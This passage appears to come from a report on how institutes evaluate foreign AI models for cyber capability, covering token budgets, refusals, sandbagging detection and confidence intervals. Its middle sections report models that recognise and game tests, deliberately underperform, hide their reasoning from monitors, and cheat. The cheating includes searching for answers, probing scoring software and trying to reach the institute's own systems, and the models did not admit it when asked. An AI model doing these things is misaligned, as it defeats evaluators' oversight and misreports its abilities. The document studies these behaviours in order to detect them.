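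Shortening pass/fail tests saved less than shortening tests with continuous scores, because each pass/fail result gives less information. The savings were large partly because the plan included ten repeats of every task. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so an institute that runs each one once has little to cut.

Some of the biggest savings came from skipping tasks. With continuous scores, the tool stopped after 54 to 142 runs, too few to cover all 200 tasks even once. Skipping tasks is acceptable when estimating an average, but it could be a serious mistake if a skipped task would have shown that the model can do something dangerous. An institute should therefore always run every task that could reveal a dangerous capability.

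Early stopping is also risky when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which delays stopping. This safeguard would not apply to a model that completes a network attack in 10% of attempts, as K3 did, even though that rate could matter a great deal. The nine settings did not trigger the safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately. In a simulation of pass/fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An institute can use the tool to decide when to stop, but it should check the margin of error with another method before publishing it.

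Stopping early is simpler when a decision has a fixed threshold. In the earlier example, the institute planned 25 attempts at a network attack and would issue a warning after three successes. It can stop at the third success, because later attempts cannot cancel the warning, or at the 23rd failure, because three successes are no longer possible. Neither rule changes the chance of a miss or a false alarm. A model that succeeds half the time would trigger the warning after six attempts on average.

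Optstop needs the tasks to be in random order, which is good practice even without Optstop. If the host breaks down halfway through a randomly ordered benchmark, the completed half is still a fair sample. If the tasks ran from easy to hard, the completed half would make the model look more capable than it is.

### The 72-hour proposal

In *Red Lines* (CNAS, 12 June 2026), Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, proposes that the US Commerce Department produce risk assessments within 72 hours. Classified findings would go to the government, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours.

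In its full report, CNAS proposes applying the deadline to new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The assessment would cover capabilities and security flaws. At a minimum, it would repeat three kinds of test that CAISI ran in 2025, which measure whether attackers can hijack the model, whether users can get around its refusals, and whether it censors its answers. Remler asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year for the work.

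He argues that even a preliminary assessment is better than letting American companies adopt a model that no independent evaluator has examined. CAISI's earlier assessments came out weeks or months after each model's release, but testing caused only part of the delay. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report nine days after the date on its cover, so a faster sign-off might have saved that time without cutting any tests.

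Speed matters most before a model's weights are released. The K3 finding gave defenders four days' notice that a model able to complete a simulated network attack was about to become downloadable. A month later, the same finding would have been much less useful, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The K3 assessment missed Remler's deadline and reported none of the three kinds of test in his minimum set. Those tests are quicker to run than a cyber range exercise, and an institute could probably run small versions of them through an API in three days. But the results would describe Moonshot's service, including any filters it applies, and the downloaded weights might behave differently.

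The other danger is that an institute publishes a wrong result. Under a 72-hour deadline, Japan's institute might have had to publish its misleading first score for GLM-5.3 before anyone had read the logs. That deadline is reasonable for reporting what a model did in a few tests, but it doesn't leave enough time to show that the model is weak or safe.

### A publication schedule

An institute can meet the need for speed by publishing in stages and announcing the dates in advance.

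| Time after release | Tests | What to publish | What not to claim yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | A setup check, part of a public cyber benchmark, and newly written questions on refusals, hijacking and censorship | What the model did, the type of access, the settings, and a list of everything untested | That the model cannot do something, or how it ranks overall |
| Two weeks | The short set agreed in advance, on downloaded weights if possible, with at least one reference model rerun | Comparisons with named models, margins of error, and imputed scores marked as such | Anything about domains the short set left out |
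| Two months | The full set, including fine-tuning and attempts to remove refusals | A complete assessment that confirms, corrects or withdraws each earlier finding | That the model contains no hidden behaviour |

For K3, the first report would have been due on 19 July and the second on 30 July. The weights were due on 27 July, which would have left the institutes three days to get a very large model working and test it. In a case like this, the institute should publish its API results after two weeks and set a new date, two weeks after it gets the weights, for the tests that need them.

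If an institute skips the final report because a newer model has appeared, it should say so and mark the earlier findings as incomplete. For K3, the two-month report would have been due on 16 September, five weeks before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

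## Telling inability apart from a poor test

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test is faulty. Most faults in a test, such as a broken tool or a budget that runs out, make a model look weaker than it is. Leaving aside luck and cheating, a score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and a better test might produce a higher score.

An evaluator with a low score should check the possible causes in this order:

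1. a faulty setup
2. an unsuitable prompt or scaffold
3. too small a token budget
4. refusals
5. sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance
6. real inability

Evaluators should start with the common causes that are easy to check, partly because an ordinary fault can look like sandbagging. When GLM-5.3 failed to call the grading tool in Japan's first test, someone looking for sandbagging might have thought they had found it. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search of the institute's past test runs, across many models and tasks, for overt signs of sandbagging. Researchers found none, but they did find some evaluation awareness and some "soft refusals", in which a model avoids a task without openly declining it.

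### Prompts and scaffolds

Reproducing a published score and reading the logs will catch most setup faults, but a prompt can change scores even when the setup works. CAISI published the Z.ai prompt that changed GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. The prompt gives no mathematical help and only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in a fixed format. Perhaps it helped mainly by making the final answer easier to find and score. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 came second of five models on the SMT 2025 competition problems, and a drop of 5% would have put it last.

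UK AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum capability of open-weight models, because it did not tune the setup to them. An underestimate is plausible, but AISI judged its size to be slight rather than measuring it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone can't show how many more tasks a model would solve with better engineering.

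An institute could record each model's score before any tuning, after one day of an engineer's work, and after five. If the last four days still add several points, more tuning would probably raise the score further. Each model in a comparison should get the same amount of effort, and engineers should tune on separate practice tasks so that they don't fit the setup to the test. When CAISI tests whether attackers can hijack a model, it similarly picks the strongest attack using one set of scenarios and measures that attack's success on another.

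### What larger token budgets reveal

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported work on token budgets done with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

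*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended this work at UK AISI to other subjects. It tested six American models on 398 tasks from five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue. Models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of its usual range to the study's limit.

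| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
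| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains look small because the usual budgets are already large. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

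In half of the attempts, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers then raised the score by 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 points without feedback. Such feedback is generous for an exam but realistic for a cyberattack, because an attacker can usually see whether the attack has worked.

An evaluator can use the same token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget worked best for question sets and worst for tasks in which the model works inside a computer system. In a cyber range, five attempts of 2.5 million tokens are therefore a poor substitute for one of 12.5 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved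 results by up to 59%.

### How budgets change the apparent pace of progress

UK AISI often describes progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the leading models' time horizon in cyber doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, it found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month and 60% figures cover different periods.

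The larger budget also raised the estimated horizon of the current leading models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when UK AISI published its earlier estimate.

The trend changes because newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap hides more of their ability. A comparison between a new Chinese model and an older American one could therefore understate the Chinese model's ability. This did not affect UK AISI's July comparison, whose conclusion still held at 50 million tokens. A low cap is a more serious problem for a claim that a model cannot do something at all.

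### Choosing a budget

An institute can partly predict the token budget a task needs from how long the task would take a person. Across 289 cyber and software tasks, UK AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, with wide variation. No model completed the 20-hour attack in "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator caps a task of that length at one million, they learn almost nothing about the model's ability from a failure.

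After the test, the evaluator can check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the growth rate as:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The value g is the number of points a model's score would gain from ten times the token budget if it kept rising at the same rate. A value below 1 counts as flat. If a model scores 30% at 25 million tokens and 33% at 50 million, g is about 10, so the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit. All ten models that UK AISI tested on its shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. METR (2026) suggests that a single score is good enough when a larger budget barely changes it, but that evaluators need to account for the budget when a larger one raises the score substantially.

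A step limit or a badly designed scaffold can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove inability. CAISI capped ExploitBench attempts at 300 messages, so a model could reach the cap with plenty of tokens left.

Token budgets from different institutes can be hard to compare because institutes may count tokens differently. CAISI gave models one million "weighted" tokens for each CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzle, counting output tokens in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose an attempt uses 1 million output tokens, 2 million unique input tokens and 97 million that the model rereads. UK AISI would count this as 100 million tokens, while CAISI would count it as 3.4 million. With the same mix, CAISI's cap would allow about 29 million unweighted tokens.

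Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The lowest point is useful to defenders because it shows what an attack might cost, but a well-funded attacker could spend more.

### Refusals and fair comparisons

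A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the tasks a few times. If refusals persist, the evaluator can report the score as a range. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 20 would solve between 40 and 60 if it attempted them all, provided the rest of the test is sound. For an open-weight model, the institute can also test a copy with the trained refusals removed, since an attacker could make one. CAISI did not test such a copy of any model in its GLM-5.2 report.

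In CAISI's capability tests, all the models kept their trained refusals and ran without system-level safeguards. The American models had these safeguards switched off, and CAISI's private copy of GLM-5.2 had none. Whether these settings are fair to the Chinese models depends on the question the tests are meant to answer.

| Question | Effect of CAISI's settings |
|---|---|
| Which model is better at mathematics or ordinary software work? | Almost none, because these tasks rarely trigger safeguards |
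| Which model has the greater cyber ability? | Small, unless one model's trained refusals stop it more often |
| What can an ordinary customer get from each model? | Overstates the American models, whose public versions have filters |
| What could an attacker do with a private copy of GLM-5.2? | Understates it on any task where trained refusals lowered the score |

GLM-5.2 did not refuse ExploitBench tasks in CAISI's safeguards test, so refusals probably did not lower its score on that benchmark. The capability gap there looks real. However, an attacker choosing between a filtered American service and an unfiltered copy of GLM-5.2 might get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is the weaker model.

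For its safeguards tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and ran GLM-5.2 without any. This fairly compares a public American service with a self-hosted Chinese model, but it does not cover Z.ai's own service, which may also have filters.

It would be harder to compare a closed Chinese model fairly. UK AISI can get some developers to switch off their cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. Without such an arrangement, it would have to test a Chinese model through the public API with the filters on. If it then compared the results with unfiltered American scores, it would overstate the American lead. It could avoid this by also testing the American models through their public services and publishing both sets of scores.

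### Models that recognise a test

Neo Research tested models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research used a test developed by Anthropic, which puts a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or continued operation. The researchers looked at whether the model recognised the situation as a test. In June 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for this evaluation awareness.

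Within a few months, the Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not better alignment, so a low score does not show that a model is well aligned.

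These figures cast more doubt on claims about safety than on claims about ability. In a capability test, recognizing the test matters only if it changes how the model does the task. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation setup in about 61% of runs on the company's own tests, against 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. K3 spent much of its reasoning trying to infer what answer the test's author wanted. That might raise a score by helping the model guess the expected answer, or lower it by using up the token budget.

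One general check is to give the model the same task in a more realistic setting and see whether the result changes. The two versions must be equally hard, or the evaluator could mistake a difference in difficulty for a reaction to being tested.

### Looking for sandbagging

UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, published in December 2025, describes an exercise that tested ten ways to detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared a set of models, training some of them to underperform, and another team tried to identify which ones. The full paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that changing the prompt did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Further training did so reliably, even when the auditors had only one correct demonstration of the task.

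Training sometimes improved honest models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to accuse a developer of building a deceptive model, but less so for an institute that only wants to know what users could do with the weights. If a little training raises the score from 20% to 60%, users can reach 60% too, whatever the reason for the low first score. The institute can report both scores without guessing at the cause.

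The exercise does not show how often these methods would work on a real foreign model. The forum post *Auditing games for sandbagging* says that ten models and one team of auditors were too few to estimate a detection rate. The exercise also used only tasks with clear right answers. The training method usually needs access to the weights, so an institute with only a public API will often have to rely on the weaker method of changing prompts.

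### What written reasoning can still show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Reading it is a quick way to find out why a model failed, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can see its reasoning. The reasoning may show that the model misread the instructions, thought a tool was broken, suspected it was being tested or decided not to help. The evaluator can then address that specific problem and test again.

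The absence of such signs is much weaker evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute still considers visible reasoning worth having, because other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Evaluators can treat a statement such as "this looks like a test" as a useful lead, but a transcript without one does not show that the model tried its best.

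### Cheating and impossible tasks

Cheating can push a score above a model's real ability. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines it as using a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the test or probed the scoring software for the answer. A model that solves 30 of 100 tasks within the rules and another five by cheating would score 35% if nobody noticed the cheating.

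UK AISI used an AI model to look for cheating in its cyber tests and found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, most of which may have failed, and the monitoring model may have missed some. The five models with published rates are all American, so an institute evaluating a Chinese model would need to measure that model's rate on its own.

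Asking the models about their conduct did not help much, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. An institute with a three-day deadline may not have time for this, but it could at least check every success that would change its conclusion.

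Cheating can also hide ability, because a model that attacks the scoring software has less of its budget left for the task. Sometimes a model cannot succeed honestly because the test is broken. In one UK AISI evaluation, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's systems. This set off a security alert. Without the alert, the institute might have recorded an ordinary failure. An institute should confirm that each important task has a working solution before it counts a failure against a model.

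### Evidence of real inability

If the model still fails repeatedly after these checks, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability. The evidence is stronger if larger budgets stop helping, different scaffolds give similar results, and the transcripts show the model getting stuck on the same problem.

Finding out what the model lacks is still worthwhile. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. UK AISI notes that the model could have lacked the cyber skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan. An evaluator could tell which by starting the model at the difficult step with a short summary of the situation. If it succeeds there, it struggles with long tasks, and a human attacker might get past that problem by taking over the planning. If it still fails with a fresh start and a generous budget, it more likely lacks the skill.

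### When a developer says it has removed an ability

Moonshot says it filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and that this cut the model's score on an exploit test from 90.5% to 81%. Even if both figures are right, the model can still do most of what the test measures. Its predecessor scored about 33%, so the filtering removed roughly a sixth of the improvement over that model.

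An institute can check the 81% on the published weights, but it can't reproduce the 90.5% without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot does not appear to have released. For defenders, it matters more whether users can restore what the filtering removed. UK AISI studied a similar safeguard in open-weight protein models and described it as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Protein models differ a great deal from Kimi, so this finding is a reason to test the claim, but it doesn't predict the result.

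The test would compare three versions of K3.1 Pro on tasks that none of them had trained on:

- the weights as Moonshot published them
- the same weights after further training on cyber security material
- the same weights after an equal amount of training on unrelated material

If the score rises towards 90% only in the second version, the cut does not last. If it rises equally in the second and third versions, the first test probably failed to show what the model could already do. If neither version improves, the institute can conclude only that the cut survived that much training. The institute should also give the original model relevant reference documents, because a capable model may pick up from them what its developer left out of its training.

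Fine-tuning a very large model takes more computing power than running it, so few attackers could fine-tune one themselves. But one group with enough chips could publish the altered weights for everyone else. The institute should report how much training it took to restore the score, and keep its own retrained copy secure.

### Before writing "we found no ability to do X"

A defensible negative finding describes a test as well as a result. For example: "In 25 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, the model did not complete the attack. Its progress stopped improving after 60 million tokens, and it refused no steps. We did not try fine-tuning." Before publishing a sentence like this, an institute should be able to answer these questions:

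- **Model:** Which version did it test, through what access, and on what dates?
- **Setup:** Did the model reproduce a known score and complete an easy task of the same kind?
- **Task:** Has someone confirmed that the task has a working solution?
- **Prompt and scaffold:** Which ones did the institute try, and how much time did it spend tuning them to this model?
- **Budget:** How many attempts, tokens and steps did the model get, and was its score still rising at the limit?
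- **Refusals:** How many tasks did the model refuse or avoid, and did repeating them help?
- **Safeguards:** Which filters and trained refusals were active, for this model and for each one in the comparison?
- **Fine-tuning:** If users can retrain the model, did the institute try it, with how much data and computing power?
- **Effort:** How many transcripts did staff read, and did any show test recognition, cheating or signs of holding back?
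- **Realistic users:** What could a likely attacker or customer try that the institute did not?

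## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

Even with a sound setup, a score depends partly on luck. A model may complete an attack on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different set of tasks would have given a different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a score based on hundreds of results, the interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Evaluators of foreign models often have far fewer results, such as ten attempts at one attack, and this approximation can then be badly wrong.

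### Intervals for small counts

Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If its true success rate is p, its chance of failing all 41 is (1 − p)^41. The "exact" interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, stops at the value of p that would produce a result this low only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^41 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/41) = 0.086

The interval therefore runs from 0 to 8.6%. An institute that wants only an upper limit can replace 0.025 with 0.05, which gives 7.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts quickly approximates this second figure, giving 7.3% here.

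The limit applies to K3's average success rate across tasks of this kind, not to each task. If K3 had a 50% chance on one of the 41 tasks and no chance on the others, its average would be 1.2%, and it would fail all 41 half the time. K3 may therefore still be able to succeed on one of the bugs.

When some attempts succeed, the calculation gives both an upper and a lower limit for the success rate. K3 completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. The upper limit is 44.5%, the success rate at which ten attempts would produce one success or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.3%, the rate at which they would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time.

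The table compares exact intervals with the usual normal approximation, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n), where n is the number of attempts.

| Result | Score | Normal approximation | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3, ExploitBench code execution: 0 of 41 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.6% |
| K3, "The Last Ones": 1 of 10 | 10% | −8.6% to 28.6% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
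| Second-best closed model: 6 of 10 | 60% | 29.6% to 90.4% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Best closed model: 7 of 10 | 70% | 41.6% to 98.4% | 34.8% to 93.3% |

The approximation fails because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, although a true rate can't be below zero. It also estimates the amount of luck from the score itself, so a score of zero appears to involve no luck. A perfect score has the same problem. CAISI reported GPT-5.5's score on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025 as 100.0 ± 0.0. If each problem counts once, the exact interval goes down to 88.4%.

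### Comparing two models

To compare K3's one success with another model's six, an institute can use Fisher's exact test. Together, the two models had seven successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, the successes would be equally likely to fall on any seven of the 20 attempts, and there are 77,520 ways to choose seven. K3 gets one success or none in 2,220 of these, or 2.9%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, giving a p-value of about 0.06. Against the model with seven successes, the same calculation gives 0.02.

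A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant, so the institute could say that K3 completes this attack less reliably than the best model. K3 also did worse than the second-best model, but the p-value for that comparison is just above 0.05. The results of those two models differ by only one attempt, so it would be a mistake to conclude that K3 trails one and matches the other. The size of the gap is also very uncertain. Newcombe's method, which combines an interval for each model, puts K3 between 17 and 81 percentage points behind the best model.

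K3's exact interval and the best model's overlap between 34.8% and 44.5%, even though the test shows a significant difference. Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal, so an institute should test the difference directly.

Selecting the best models also adds bias. UK AISI / CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had solved the attack, and gave the counts for the two most reliable. The top scores in any group tend to include some good luck, so repeating the test would probably show a slightly smaller gap.

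Reports on American models have the same problem with small counts. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. That difference is too small to rank either model above the other. Two weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The p-value for the rise from three to six is 0.37, so it could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, three times, which no model had done before.

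The gap on ExploitBench is much clearer, and luck can't plausibly explain it. K3 solved none of the 41 tasks, while the closed models solved an average of 20. Suppose one closed model had solved exactly 20. If it and K3 were equally capable, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the chance of the same model solving all 20 would be 2 × 0.5^20, or about one in 500,000.

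### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

A score can estimate either how well a model does on the benchmark's tasks or how well it would do on similar tasks outside the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the agency's statistical guidance in February 2026, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Officials usually care about generalized accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to a benchmark's 41 known bugs.

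The two questions need different standard errors. Let B be the spread in the model's true success rate from task to task, and W the typical spread between runs of the same task. With n tasks and r runs of each:

- Standard error for these tasks: √(W² / nr)
- Standard error for tasks of this kind: √(B² / n + W² / nr)

Suppose a model solves half of a 41-task benchmark on average, B is 30 points and W is 40.

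| Runs of each task | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | 7.8 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 1.4 points | 4.9 points |

Repeating the same 41 tasks enough times shrinks the first error towards zero, but the second can't fall below 4.7 points unless the institute adds new tasks.

The wrong formula can make intervals too narrow or too wide. An institute that reports only the error on the benchmark's own questions will overstate its confidence in the model's general ability. NIST also found evaluators making the opposite mistake, using the simple formula on a fixed benchmark and reporting intervals that are too wide. Two models may differ significantly on a particular set of questions but not on questions of that kind in general.

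Two sets of questions can have the same average score but differ a lot in how much scores vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, on each of which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, they answered each question less consistently, and their scores differed less from question to question. An evaluator would gain more from adding new questions in the first case and from repeating questions in the second.

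A cyber range is an extreme case. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" can show roughly how often K3 completes that attack, but they sample only one network. In July, AISI treated its comparison of open and closed models on cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the results from its 70 shorter tasks because it had only a few ranges.

### Why 16 flags are not 16 tasks

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each with 16 milestones, or "flags", which give 656 results when counted separately. If these results were independent, K3's score of 32% would have a standard error of √(0.32 × 0.68 / 656), or 1.8 percentage points.

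*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) arranges its flags in five tiers, and each tier makes the next one possible. A model first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the bug, gains some control inside the browser's protected memory, extends that control outside it, and finally takes over the program. A model that never triggers the bug will miss nearly all the later flags too, so the flags are not statistically independent. Lee and Brumley call them "independent" in the sense that the software checks each one separately.

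At the other extreme, a model might win all 16 flags or none on each task. Each task would then count as a single result, and the standard error would be √(0.32 × 0.68 / 41), or about 7 points. K3's true standard error probably lies between these figures. If c is the average correlation between two flags on the same task, the standard error is roughly 1.8 × √(1 + 15c) points. A correlation of 0.3 would make it 4.3 points, and K3's 95% interval would run from about 24% to 41%.

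An institute can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating one score for each task, finding the standard deviation of those 41 scores, and dividing it by √41. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the standard error would be 3.1 points. The same method applies to repeated runs. AISI ran its 70 shorter tasks five times each, so the standard error should be calculated from 70 task scores rather than 350 results.

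The tasks themselves may also fall into groups of similar tasks. Lee and Brumley found that several publicly available models gained some control over the browser's memory through one type of bug in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. None of them did so through bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. The average score over the benchmark's 41 tasks therefore depends on how many bugs of each type it includes. This matters less for the strongest models, since Mythos Preview succeeded with both types.

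A comparison of two models on the same tasks can be more precise than either score alone, because a hard task is usually hard for both. K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2. To find the uncertainty of that lead, the institute should subtract one model's score from the other's on each task, then divide the standard deviation of the 41 differences by √41. If that standard deviation were 15 points, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the lead would be clear. Outsiders can't do this calculation from the published averages, so institutes should publish each model's score on each task.

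### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% ± 0.9% in CAISI's report of 8 July to 24.4% in the joint assessment of K3. The 0.9% is a standard error, so the 95% interval around the first score runs from 19.6% to 23.2%. The second score is above that range.

A fairer check allows for chance in both scores. If the second score also had a standard error of 0.9, the difference of 3 points would have a standard error of √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3. The difference would then be 2.4 standard errors, and one at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

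The 0.9 itself may be too small. CAISI did not publish its formula or the number of runs, but all four ExploitBench errors in the report match those for 1,968 independent results. Three runs of 41 tasks with 16 flags each would produce that many results, while two or four runs would not fit. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's standard procedure also uses several runs of each bug. CAISI therefore seems to have treated every flag as independent.

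Replacing the 0.9 with the larger error for "tasks of this kind" would be a mistake. Both evaluations used the same 41 tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the gap. The gap might instead come from flags that rise and fall together from run to run. If this raised the standard error of each score to 1.1 points or more, the gap would no longer be significant.

The other possible explanation is a change in the setup, but the institutes have not said whether there was one. For its own report, CAISI wrote a version of the benchmark and switched on AutoNudge, apparently a feature that coaches the model during an attempt. *ExploitBench* (2026), from the blog AppSec Adventures, gives Mythos Preview's scores on the official leaderboard as 9.90 out of 16 with AutoNudge and 9.55 without it, or about 62% and 60%. CAISI measured the same model at 57.2%. Differences of 2 to 5 points between setups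 are therefore plausible, although chance may account for part of them.

KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2's score as 24.4%, the same as in the joint assessment. Both figures may have come from the official version of the benchmark, or Z.ai may have copied the institutes' number.

Until the institutes explain the change, readers should be wary of small differences between one report and another. K3 leads GLM-5.2 with either score, by 8 points with the later one and 11 with the earlier one. Its 6-point gap behind Opus 4.8 is less certain because it mixes scores from the two reports. If the change in setup raised every model's score by 3 points, the true gap would be 9 points.

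The charts make these comparisons harder because their error bars don't all show the same thing. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, the bars show one standard error on benchmark scores but 95% intervals on the charts of overall capability over time. The K3 assessment uses 95% intervals for ExploitBench. A reader comparing the two ExploitBench charts might think the second measurement was half as precise, when only the meaning of the bars had changed.

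The type of bar also affects how readers should judge a gap between two scores. If two equally long standard-error bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence of a difference. For 95% intervals, it is about 0.006. AISI's July chart of progress through "The Last Ones" instead shows a band from the worst of ten runs to the best. Extra runs can only widen that band, whereas they usually narrow a confidence interval. Institutes should label the type of bar on every chart and preferably use 95% intervals throughout.

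### When two models look "comparable"

In its December test on three new cyber ranges, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro "performs comparably" to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus software; the model starts inside | 3 of 10; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10; step 19 on average |
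| Doing Life Advanced | A patched network; the model starts outside and can attack only an exposed website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no deliberate attack route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The p-value for three successes against two is 1, because five successes can't be split more evenly. But that doesn't prove the two models are equal. By Newcombe's method, Kimi's true success rate on Doing Life could be anywhere from 26 percentage points below Mythos 5's to 44 points above it.

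Ten attempts with each model would usually be too few to detect even a large difference. If one model succeeded 20% of the time and the other 50%, Fisher's test would show a significant difference in only about 13% of such evaluations. To raise that to 80%, AISI would need about 45 attempts with each model. AISI acknowledged that its 10 to 12 attempts per range could not rule out modest differences.

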